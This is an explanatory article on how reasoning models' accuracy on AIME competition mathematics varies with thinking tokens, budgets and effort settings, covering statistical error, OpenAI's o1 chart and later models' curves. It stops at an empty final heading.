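# How accuracy on competition mathematics changes with thinking time in reasoning models

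## What do these curves measure?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a chain of thought, often many pages long, before it gives its answer. It produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the tokens in the chain of thought are called thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a manual page for developers using its Claude models, describes how the model uses the chain to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon those that do not hold up. Anthropic charges for thinking tokens and shows users at most a summary of them, but it reports their number, so an outsider can relate the length of a chain to the correctness of the answer without reading the chain.

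In September 2024 OpenAI published a chart on which the accuracy of its o1 model rose as the model used more computation on each problem, and developers and academics have drawn many such charts since. The vertical axis usually gives pass@1, the share of problems that the model answers correctly with a single attempt at each, often averaged over repeated runs. The horizontal axis gives computation, most often counted in thinking tokens, on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling takes up the same width. The number of thinking tokens that a model may use on one problem is its thinking budget. Dividing tokens by the model's speed gives thinking time, so at 100 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens take one minute.

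### The test

Most of these charts use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) started it in 1983 as a step between its large open contest and the national olympiad. Under the MAA's current rules, a paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, or 12 minutes a question, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA invites at least the top 2.5 percent of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5 percent on the AMC 12, its two qualifying contests. It sets two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, and a student may take only one. MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II* (2024) says the two have different questions of equal difficulty. Models are tested on both, so an AIME set consists of the 30 problems from one year.

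The format suits machine testing. Each answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it without judging a proof. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, which is why Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* calls guessing "almost futile". The questions get harder through the exam, so a model rarely gets all of them or none. There is also a new exam every year, which a model whose training ended earlier cannot have seen.

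OpenAI had a more immediate reason to use the AIME. According to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the leading models did so well on two older sets of mathematics questions, MATH and GSM8K, that these no longer told the models apart. On the 2024 AIME, its previous model, GPT-4o, solved about a tenth of the problems and o1 about three quarters, so scores had plenty of room to vary with thinking time. Anthropic used the same contest for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet curve in February 2025, as Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* pointed out, and *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) described mathematics as still the main testbed for this kind of work. By 2026 the AIME was also close to being too easy to tell the leading models apart. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured 99.7 percent for OpenAI's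 GPT-5.6 Sol on that year's set.

### Token limits, effort settings and sorted chains

Two charts can have the same horizontal-axis label but show results from different experiments, because researchers vary a model's thinking time in several ways.

Some of these curves come from setting a hard limit on thinking tokens. When the model reaches the limit, software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model must answer from what it has written so far. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with an open model as half of a technique called budget forcing, and the Qwen3 models enforce their budgets in a similar way. Each point on such a curve is the accuracy of chains interrupted at that length. Up to the cut, the model writes exactly what it would have written without a limit, which makes the comparison clean in one respect. But it may be unfair to short budgets,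 because a model that had learned to be brief might use its first 2,000 tokens better.

Commercial models more often come with a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which changes how long the model tends to think without fixing a number of tokens. Sun and colleagues list several ways developers implement it: OpenAI's gpt-oss was trained to respond to effort keywords in its instructions, Kimi K3's training penalised work that exceeded a token budget for the problem, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with an effort value and a per-token penalty. They conclude from their own measurements that effort acts more like "a fixed multiplier on computation" than an upper limit that adjusts to the difficulty of the task. To plot a curve, researchers have to run the model at each setting and count the tokens afterwards. The same setting name can also mean different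 things in different models. "High" is the lowest reasoning level in GLM-5.2, but in Claude Sonnet 5 it is above low and medium. An effort curve therefore shows what a particular product delivers for a given average number of tokens, and its shape can reflect how training changed the model's behaviour at each setting as well as the effect of longer reasoning.

Another way to draw the curve is to let the model finish each chain on its own and then sort the chains by length. Length is then an outcome of the run, and hard problems tend to produce long chains, which is why Muennighoff and colleagues used chain length as a sign of difficulty when choosing their training questions. Suppose a model solves 20 easy problems with 95 percent accuracy in about 3,000 tokens each and 10 hard ones with 40 percent accuracy in about 20,000. A chart of the sorted chains falls from 95 to 40 percent, even though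 the model might have done worse on the hard problems with less time. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a more careful version, which they call rejection sampling, in which they drew new chains for a given problem until one fitted the budget. That holds difficulty constant but not luck, since a chain that hits on the right idea early will tend to be both short and correct.

Even when a maximum budget is stated, the model may not use exactly that amount. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the manual page for Claude models that accept a token budget, calls the budget "a target rather than a strict cap". The model may stop well before reaching it, and the only hard limit is a separate one on the total output, thinking plus answer. A 2025 version of the page described the budget as a maximum that the model might not use in full, especially above 32,000 tokens. The caption to the AIME curve in Anthropic's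 *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) likewise notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "generally stops short" of its budget.

Because a model can stop thinking before it uses its full budget, the right-hand end of a budget curve can overstate how much thinking increased. For example, if the average chain takes 15,000 tokens under a budget of 32,000 and 17,000 under a budget of 64,000, the chart shows a doubling, but thinking has grown by only 13 percent. If accuracy hardly changes, that is weak evidence that more thinking would not have helped, because the model did little more of it. Plotting the average number of tokens used avoids this problem but doesn't show the budget the user set. The problem no longer arises for Claude models from version 4.7 onward, which reject a fixed token budget and take an effort setting instead.

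### What log-linear means

Anthropic's 2025 post says that accuracy on mathematics questions improves "logarithmically" with the number of thinking tokens allowed. A curve of this kind is log-linear, and its formula is

A(T) = a + b log2(T),

where T is the budget, A(T) the accuracy in percent, a the accuracy at T = 1, and b the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. The slope b is the curve's points per doubling.

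If T is the number of tokens in thousands, a = 40 and b = 6, the model scores 40 percent with 1,000 tokens, 46 with 2,000, 52 with 4,000, 58 with 8,000, 64 with 16,000 and 70 with 32,000. These six scores lie on a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic. On an ordinary axis they form a curve that rises steeply at first and then more slowly, because the first gain of six percentage points takes 1,000 extra tokens and the last takes 16,000. The number of extra tokens needed for each further percentage point grows in proportion to the number already used.

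A log-linear formula can describe only part of a curve, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. The curve in the example would reach that limit after ten doublings, at about a million tokens. Real curves flatten before then, towards a ceiling set by the test or the model.

### What 30 problems can resolve

An AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that forcing their model to think longer raised its accuracy on the 2024 set from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems (from 15 correct to 17).

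How much such a gain means depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n problems, each attempted once. With p = 0.5 and n = 30, it is 9.1 points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a model that scores 50 percent could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. Using two years' papers instead of one lowers the standard error only to 6.5 points.

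Two kinds of chance go into those 9 points. A model that attempts the same problem twice may get it right once and wrong once; Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. He uses the name data noise for the accident of which problems the examiners set, since another 30 of equal standing would have suited the model better or worse. Averaging over repeated attempts shrinks prediction noise towards zero and leaves data noise where it was. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems. Applied to 30 problems, his formula gives these figures:

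| Attempts at each problem | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| unlimited | 5.3 |

Measured intervals are similarly wide. Sun and colleagues ran each model ten times on every problem of AIME 2026 and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the problems at random, keeping each problem's ten attempts together. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller sibling of Sol, scored 75.7 percent at low effort, with an interval from 65 to 85 percent. Treating the 300 attempts as 300 separate problems would have halved the interval's width, but Miller warns against this because ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

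Switching off the randomness doesn't help either. At a temperature of zero, which Muennighoff and colleagues used, a model always picks the most likely next token, so repeated runs agree. But a problem that the model would otherwise solve 60 percent of the time may count as fully solved, and one that it would solve 40 percent of the time as fully failed. In Miller's true-or-false example, this rounding triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove.

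If you care only about those 30 AIME problems, prediction noise is the only source of error. Data noise also matters when the problems are used to represent competition mathematics in general, which is how nearly everyone reads the charts.

A thinking-time curve compares accuracy at different budgets, and these differences are easier to estimate than absolute scores if every budget is tested on the same problems. Wang gives the example of one model scoring 50 percent on this year's exam and another scoring 60 percent on last year's, where last year's exam may have been easier. If both models took the same exam, the ten-point gap would be stronger evidence, because a hard problem lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, so it falls more when the same problems are hard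 for both models. A single model should find mostly the same problems hard at two different budgets.

If two models near 50 percent each attempt a different set of 30 problems once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 12.9 points, and a gap has to reach about 25 points to pass the usual test of significance. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, giving both models the same questions reduces the error of the difference to roughly that of a single score. For the AIME, that means a threshold near 18 points. Repeated attempts then help much more than they do for a single score, because the remaining error is mostly prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points without shared questions or repeated attempts, and 2 to 4 points with both. If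 the AIME behaved the same way, the equivalent range would be roughly 5 to 9 points because it has fewer questions.

The gain from a single doubling of the budget, perhaps five points, is therefore at the edge of what one AIME set can detect, even with many attempts. The rise over a whole curve can be estimated much more reliably. If the two ends are five doublings apart and the paired difference between them has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the slope is only 0.6 points per doubling. The error on a dip or kink between two neighbouring budgets is not reduced in this way.

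Even many repeated attempts may not be enough to detect very small differences in accuracy. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) estimates how many attempts per question it would take to detect a one-point difference between two rules for choosing a model's next token. It compares the rules on the same questions and with linked random draws, both of which reduce noise. Three larger tests needed between 8 and 32 attempts per question. AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, needed about 210, or 6,300 chains for each rule, and at the pessimistic end of the paper's estimate of data noise, no number of attempts would be enough. The paper varied the sampling rule and not the thinking budget, and the difference between two budgets might vary more or less from problem to problem than the difference between two sampling rules. But a curve of AIME 2025 accuracy against thinking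 budget rests on the same 30 problems, which are probably too few to measure a one-point change reliably.

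## What did OpenAI's o1 chart show, and has it been reproduced?

OpenAI published the chart on 12 September 2024, in the post that announced o1. It consists of two scatter plots of pass@1 accuracy on the AIME against compute (the amount of computation), which is on a logarithmic scale. The left plot shows the compute OpenAI used to train o1, so each dot is the model at some stage of its training. The right plot shows test-time compute, which the model uses while it works on the problems. Accuracy rises with compute in both. OpenAI captioned the chart "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute" and, in the text of the post, equated test-time compute with time spent thinking.

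OpenAI put no numbers or units on either horizontal axis, so the one on the right-hand plot might be in tokens, seconds or processor operations. It also didn't explain how it got o1 to think for longer or shorter. A hard token limit and an effort setting would give different curves for the same model, and either could have produced the dots. Sorting finished chains of thought by length is a less likely method, since it tends to produce a falling curve.

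The chart also had no error bars, and OpenAI did not give the number of attempts behind each dot or the year of the AIME exams. Its table of results suggests that it averaged over repeated runs, because o1's pass@1 on the 2024 exams was 74.4 percent, or 22.3 problems out of 30, and a single run can only produce a whole number. But that score is for only one level of thinking, the "maximal test-time compute setting", and OpenAI did not state how many runs went into it.

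Five months later, OpenAI published a similar figure for competition mathematics in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), again without describing the experiment. The way OpenAI selected solutions elsewhere in the paper suggests that it took long thinking as a sign of a good answer. For each of the six problems in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it drew 1,024 solutions from o3, the successor to o1, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most compute. They scored 395.64 out of 600, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI compared this score with that of an older system, o1-ioi, but not with the score of 50 solutions picked at random from the same 1,024, so the result does not isolate the effect of longer thinking.

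### Why the two horizontal axes cannot be compared

The plots look alike, but training and thinking are not interchangeable ways to raise accuracy. A developer pays for training once and then uses the trained model on every later problem, while each problem needs its own test-time compute. The same distance along the compute axis may represent millions of dollars in the left plot and a few cents in the right one. Because the compute axes have no numbers, a reader cannot convert one into the other.

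It is also unclear what compute the training axis counts. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text (pre-training). To make a reasoning model, they then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined a later OpenAI chart that placed o1 and o3 on one training axis. The earliest version of o1 on that chart had used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25 percent on the AIME. Epoch AI concluded that the axis probably showed only RL compute, since a model with so little total training would be unlikely to score that well. The same probably applies to the 2024 chart, whose left-hand axis would then leave out pre-training compute.

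Training compute and test-time compute may not have varied separately. RL teaches a model to use longer chains of thought well, so o1 may have thought for longer as its training went on. If so, part of the rise in the left-hand plot came from extra thinking. OpenAI did not say whether it held test-time compute fixed in that plot, or which stage of training it used for the right-hand plot.

### How people read the chart

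The day after the announcement, the ARC Prize, a competition built on visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, published its own tests of o1-preview, an early version of the model. Its report, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), describes the right-hand plot as log-linear. It argues that a single benchmark score therefore no longer means much for such a model, because the score depends on how much compute the tester allows. It also criticises OpenAI for fixing one point on the curve and hiding the details, when it could have let developers choose the point.

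ARC Prize also argued that accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of compute as long as an external verifier could recognise the right answer. On the AIME, o1 had to commit to one answer without a verifier, so ARC Prize's argument does not imply that the trend would continue there.

Others were less cautious. Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, said that the longer the model thinks, the better it does on reasoning tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers*, the model thought for only a few seconds at the time, but OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days or weeks. The essay *Test time compute scaling for OpenAI o1 is a huge deal* called the upper bound "unbounded" and imagined a run of 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Ten seconds to 100,000 is more than 13 doublings, and the plot covers only about half as many.

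That last figure comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, who worked out the scale that OpenAI had removed. He first estimated it from the unnumbered axes in an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* His preprint a month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, cites a 2025 version of the chart on which OpenAI had printed relative amounts of compute. That version confirmed his reading that each compute axis spans almost exactly a factor of 100. Over that range, he estimates that accuracy rises from roughly 20 to 80 percent in the test-time plot and from about 33 to 66 percent in the training plot.

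A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so the test-time line gains about nine points per doubling and the training line about five. At nine points per doubling, a model at 80 percent would reach 100 after little more than two more doublings. Because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, the line could not continue on this test out to a day of thinking, even if o1 kept improving.

Ord's figures are rounded readings from a plot, and the top one is a few points above the 74.4 percent in OpenAI's table. The gap may come from rounding or from a difference in the problems used. It matters little for the rise with thinking time, but more for Ord's main argument, which is about training. Since the training slope is about half the test-time slope, he concluded that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking. His end points of 33 and 66 percent, taken literally,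 give a factor of roughly 4,000, because a small change in a slope on a logarithmic axis becomes a large change in the multiple of compute. He found support for the 10,000-fold figure in the later o3 chart, where accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agreed that adding thinking time often seems more efficient than adding RL for problems that a model can solve at all. It objected that the slopes were based on only a few data points and that such trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see, and it advised taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The objection concerns the comparison between the two plots. The estimate that thinking compute varied about 100-fold is better supported, because Ord could check it against the printed labels.

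### A reconstruction with o1-mini

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's experiment because the full o1 did not come out until December 2024, and the versions on sale before then had no control for thinking time. Hugh Zhang and Celia Chen instead tested o1-mini, a smaller, cheaper model released alongside o1-preview, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They call the result a reconstruction, not a replication. It uses a different model and their own method of varying the length of the thinking, and its horizontal axis shows tokens.

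Zhang and Chen told o1-mini in the prompt how many tokens to use, from 2^4 (16) to 2^11 (2,048) in powers of two. The model used about eight times as many tokens as requested, so a request for 16 would yield something like 130 tokens of thinking, and a request for 2,048 about 16,000. Larger requests still produced more thinking, so they could draw a curve by counting the tokens the model had used. They used the same 30 problems for every request size, which avoids the distortion that comes from sorting finished chains of thought by length.

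Beyond about 2^14 (16,384) tokens, o1-mini did not reliably think for longer, whatever the prompt asked for. This limit leaves open whether more thinking would have raised the score. The largest requests correspond to a few minutes of work at 100 tokens a second, and the single-chain part of the curve ends there.

To test larger token budgets, Zhang and Chen switched to majority voting. They had o1-mini attempt each problem several times, took the most common answer, and counted the tokens of all the attempts together. Accuracy was about 70 percent (21 of 30 problems) at 2^17 tokens per problem, and they found no gain beyond that. This budget, about 131,000 tokens, is equivalent to eight chains of the greatest length the model would reliably produce.

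The reconstruction therefore plots two experiments on one axis. Up to about 2^14 tokens it lengthens a single chain, and after that it adds more chains and takes a vote. The plateau appears in the voting experiment, where a vote can return only the answer that the model already gives most often. On a problem where o1-mini's most common answer is wrong, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. A single chain of 131,000 tokens might have done better or worse, but this couldn't be tested with o1-mini. OpenAI also reported a gain from voting for o1, from 74 to 83 percent with 64 attempts, but separately from the pass@1 plot.

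The exact height of the plateau is also uncertain because the test had only 30 problems. A measured 70 percent is compatible with a true ceiling of 60 or 80 percent on problems of this kind. The reconstruction better supports the broader findings that o1-mini's accuracy on the AIME depends on how much it thinks, and that an outsider could see this even though OpenAI gave users no way to adjust the amount of thinking.

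*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) tested three models with downloadable weights, QwQ, DeepSeek's R1 and LIMO, and found that longer chains of thought did not consistently improve accuracy. Drawing several answers in parallel worked better for these models than having them revise one. So a model that can write long chains of thought does not necessarily become more accurate as they get longer. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's chart, because the paper tested different models and OpenAI never disclosed how it varied the length of o1's thinking. The closest match from another developer is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord found that its accuracy rose with almost the same slope as o1's, though on a different set of AIME problems.

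### What the chart established

The rise was much too large to be noise. If OpenAI had used a single AIME set and attempted each problem only once, the 60-point difference between scores of 20 and 80 percent would have a standard error of about 10 points, even if the two scores came from different problems. OpenAI's claim that o1 does better when it thinks for longer was therefore sound for this test, over a 100-fold range of compute.

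The straight line on the chart is weaker evidence of a logarithmic relationship than it appears. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025), Ord suggested that the straight stretch between 20 and 80 percent was probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, which flattens at both ends. That stretch covers only a few doublings, with a handful of dots and no error bars, so nobody could tell a true logarithm from the steep part of an S. The plot also ends before any flattening, so it doesn't show where o1's accuracy would level off.

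The chart's shape also doesn't show what the model was doing with the extra compute, because careful reasoning and repeated guessing can look the same when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had entered the ARC Prize, had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the puzzle's worked examples. His accuracy reached 43 percent and also rose log-linearly with the number of programs. Ord found the same pattern in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper whose experiments ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right.

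Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but he thought OpenAI's data offered little evidence either way. He asked developers to plot a model at several levels of compute next to curves for brute-force sampling and for people working under time limits. To show progress between two models, their curves would at least have to overlap on the compute axis. OpenAI's 2024 plot shows only one model's curve, without any of these comparisons.

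## What do the curves of later models look like?

The newest curves come from Sun and colleagues, who tested eight models on AIME 2026 at three to five effort settings each, with ten attempts per problem and a limit of 128,000 output tokens per attempt. Because of the price of the top setting, max, they skipped it for the three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, so those four curves stop short of the longest thinking available to customers.

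The table gives their scores in percent. Its last four rows come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with downloadable weights and about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Xhigh means extra high, and a dash marks a setting with no score. The cost column shows the average amount Sun and colleagues spent per attempt on a model's AIME runs, across all the settings they tried.

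| Model | Exam | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max | Cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | – | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 | – | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 | – | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 46.0 | – | – | 86.3 | – | 90.7 | 5.0 |
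| Inkling | 2026 | 25.7 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 93.7 | – | 94.3 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | – | 65.7 | – | 89.0 | – | 90.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 65.0 | 96.3 | – | 97.3 | – | 95.3 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | – | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | – | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2024 | – | 56.3 | 80.4 | 95.8 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2024 | – | 42.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | – | – | – |

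### Where the 2026 models stop gaining

Four of the eight models improve a lot between low and high effort and very little after that. Claude Sonnet 5 gains 24 points from low to high and another 0.6 from high to the top setting. The corresponding gains are 23 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3, 19 and 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 16 and 0.6 for Inkling.

Two other models are close to their best score at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol starts at 96.7 percent and fails only one of 300 attempts at high effort, so it has almost no room to improve at xhigh. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 96.3, 97.3 and 95.3 percent at its three settings with thinking switched on. The final drop is six attempts in 300, too small a difference to show that the longest thinking lowered accuracy.

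GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.2 were still improving at the highest settings tested, so their curves give no reason to think that either model had reached its ceiling. Terra gains under three points between low and high, then almost five between high and xhigh. The late rise may be real, or the score at high may have been unlucky. The intervals for high (86 to 98 percent) and xhigh (94 to 99 percent) overlap, although a paired comparison would be more sensitive. GLM-5.2 gains 4.4 points between high and max.

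Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both finish at 90.7 percent accuracy, but GLM-5.2 seems to fail repeatedly on a handful of problems and Kimi K3 occasionally on a larger number. GLM-5.2's interval at max runs from 81 to 98 percent and Kimi K3's from 85 to 95. These intervals come from resampling problems, so they are wider when a model's failures are concentrated on a few problems. More thinking might help with one kind of failure and not the other, which is relevant to why the curves level off.

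Scores with thinking disabled don't belong on the same curve as the others. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 79.7 percent with thinking disabled and 72.3 percent at low effort, so including the first score would make its curve start with a fall. A model with thinking disabled can still work through a problem in its visible answer, and Sonnet 5 may do this more than Terra, which drops to 7.3 percent without thinking.

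### Cost, tokens and time

The settings are not evenly spaced in tokens, so the table can't be turned directly into points per doubling, but cost gives a rough idea of the spacing. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of the same 30 problems in July 2026 and paid an average of 8.0 cents per attempt at high effort. If Sun and colleagues paid about the same at high, and no more than that at none, low and medium, those four settings account for at most $96 of the $217 they spent on the model. That leaves about $121 for the 300 attempts at xhigh, or 40 cents each. On that estimate, xhigh costs five times as much as high, or 2.3 doublings, and scores 0.6 points higher. The slope at the top of the curve is then about a quarter of a point per doubling, compared with the nine or so points that Ord read off OpenAI's o1 chart. The estimate would be off if the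 price or the prompt changed the cost between the two studies, but it would have to be badly wrong for the slope to reach one point per doubling.

The cost of an attempt varies widely. At high effort, the median attempt in Moon's runs cost 4.2 cents, half the mean, while one attempt in twenty cost more than 31 cents. When the model did think, it used a median of about 3,400 thinking tokens. On a curve plotted against average tokens, a few hard problems therefore largely determine each point's horizontal position, and two settings may differ a lot in average length while the typical problem takes about as long at both.

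Moon timed the first 20 problems, which he ran one after another. The median wait was 16.7 seconds for Sonnet 5 at high effort and 7.8 seconds for Terra at medium effort, its default. Claude Fable 5, a more expensive Anthropic model, had a median of 17.8 seconds, but its longest attempt took just over eight minutes. It solved all 30 problems with one attempt at each.

Moon's experiment also gives an idea of the noise, because he compared two ways of requesting the same effort setting. Half the Sonnet 5 requests specified high effort, and the other half omitted the setting, which the documentation says defaults to high. The explicit requests scored 92.7 percent and the others 91.3. The gap of 1.3 points has an interval from −2.7 to +4.7, and the explicit requests cost about a cent more on average. He always sent the explicit request in each pair first, so he can't rule out an effect of the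 order. Several of the gains at the top of the table are no larger than this 1.3-point gap.

The gap between the two studies is even larger. Sun and colleagues measured 96.7 percent for Sonnet 5 at high effort, four to five points above both of Moon's figures for the same model on the same problems. Moon set a lower output limit of 64,000 tokens, but no attempt in his main runs came close to exhausting it without an answer. The studies also used different prompts and different rules for extracting answers, and some of Moon's failures were responses that contained no answer. Comparing scores across studies therefore adds an error that neither study's interval includes.

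One of Moon's problems shows that a model can do little or no thinking even at a high effort setting. With the setting omitted, Sonnet 5 answered problem 11 of the 2026 set wrongly on all five attempts, each of which cost less than a tenth of a cent, too little to pay for any real thinking. With high effort specified, some attempts also produced cheap wrong answers, but one was correct and cost 39 cents, about 600 times as much. Moon chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the model used no thinking tokens in 9 of the 150 attempts with high effort specified. Part of the benefit of a higher setting may be a better chance that the model starts thinking.

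Much of the money spent at a high setting goes on problems that the model would have solved at a low one. Sun and colleagues calculated what would happen if a user tried the lowest setting first and moved to the highest only after a wrong answer. On AIME 2026, this matched or beat always using the highest setting for every model, at a median saving of 25 percent. A contestant couldn't use this method because it requires checking the first answer against the key. It also gives the model a second try that the fixed setting doesn't get.

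### The curves of 2025

The gpt-oss models provide an example of an effort curve on an exam that is harder for the model. On AIME 2025, the larger model gains 29.6 percentage points from low to medium effort and 12.5 from medium to high, while the smaller model gains 35.0 and 19.6. All the scores without tools are multiples of 1/240, which fits eight attempts at each of 30 problems.

OpenAI plotted these scores against the average length of the chain of thought plus answer and described the returns as generally log-linear on most tasks. The AIME 2025 scores fit a log-linear curve only if the settings are unevenly spaced, with 2.4 times as many doublings of length between low and medium as between medium and high for the larger model, and 1.8 times as many for the smaller. If each step instead quadrupled the length, the curves would bend, with the larger model gaining about 15 points per doubling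 from low to medium and 6 from medium to high, and the smaller model about 17 and then 10. The quadrupling is only an illustration, because the only length in the card's text is an average of over 20,000 thinking tokens per AIME problem for the smaller model.

Part of any flattening in a curve comes from accuracy getting close to 100 percent. One way to allow for this is to use the ratio of right to wrong answers. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's ratio rises from 0.6 at low effort to 2.6 at medium and 11 at high, a little over fourfold at each step. The larger model's rises from 1.0 to 4.0 to 12.3. By this measure, the step to high effort helped nearly as much as the step to medium, even though it added far fewer percentage points.

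Letting the models run Python code also changes the curve. With tools, the larger model scores 72.9, 91.6 and 97.9 percent on AIME 2025. Tools add 22 points at low effort and 5 at high, so the gain from low to high shrinks from 42 points to 25. Because a model's curve can look flatter with tools than without them, even on the same problems and at the same settings, the two curves should not appear on the same chart.

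Anthropic drew its logarithmic curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2024 using token budgets rather than effort settings. Its token counts include the final write-up, which makes the slope slightly steeper. If the write-up took 500 tokens, a chain of 1,000 tokens would appear at 1,500 and a chain of 32,000 at 32,500. The distance between them would shrink from 5 doublings to 4.4, and the same rise in accuracy would look about an eighth steeper. This barely changes the curve's general shape, but it can distort a close comparison of two developers' slopes.

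### A line through many models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to see how these curves have changed from one model release to the next. He was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international halt to superintelligence development, enforced partly by limits on training compute. Such limits would be weaker if a model could make up for less training by thinking longer, so he looked for signs that the gains from extra thinking no longer run out.

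He used results on four tests, including AIME 2025, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models. He grouped the models by half-year of release and sorted their runs by number of output tokens into eight bands, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He then averaged the ten highest scores in each band, which gave one curve for each release period.

The curves flatten in every period and on every test. They move upward over time, so newer models score higher for the same number of tokens. On AIME, the slope falls steadily from one half-year to the next, while on the other tests it rises and falls without a trend. The number of tokens used by the top-scoring run has generally grown, which Ruiloba Portilla takes as a sign that newer models can use more thinking before it stops helping. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not score highest.

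These findings describe a population of models, and any single model may behave differently. For example, an older model might rise from 40 to 52 percent as its thinking grows from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, and a newer one from 70 to 82 percent between 8,000 and 32,000. Each gains six points per doubling. But a line from the older model's lowest point to the newer one's highest gains 42 points over four doublings, or 10.5 points per doubling. The extra 4.5 points per doubling come from better training, which happened to coincide with longer chains of thought.

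Joining points from different models can also make thinking look useless. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that DeepSeek's R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025 but scored 56.0 percent to Claude's 58.7. A line through those two points slopes slightly down, but this is only evidence that R1 used its tokens less efficiently. Moon's results also come from three products with different training and prices. Terra scored 93 percent at 2.3 cents an attempt, Sonnet 5 scored 91 to 93 percent at 7 to 8 cents, and Fable 5 scored 100 percent at 22 cents. A line through these points would stay flat and then rise, but it would not be the curve of any one model.

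Averaging the ten best runs in each band also distorts the curves, because a band with sixty runs will usually have a better top ten than a band with twelve, even if the models in both are equally good. Commercial models cluster at some lengths and are scarce at others, so some of the rise and flattening may reflect how many runs each band contains. Ruiloba Portilla fitted the slopes without the runs beyond the peak score, which is reasonable for measuring how fast accuracy rises but leaves any decline out of the fit. The token count at the peak depends on one run, so it is sensitive to luck, especially on a test where several models score almost the same.

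A simpler explanation for the falling AIME slope than weaker returns to thinking is that newer models start closer to 100 percent. Sol's curve in the table is nearly flat for this reason, so it doesn't show that Sol gains less from thinking than Luna does. Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the main limit of his analysis and says there are too few runs to tell whether returns are diminishing more slowly for models with the same training compute. The plateaus are the best-supported part of his analysis, since most of the single-model curves on AIME 2026 also flatten.

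### Old exams and new ones

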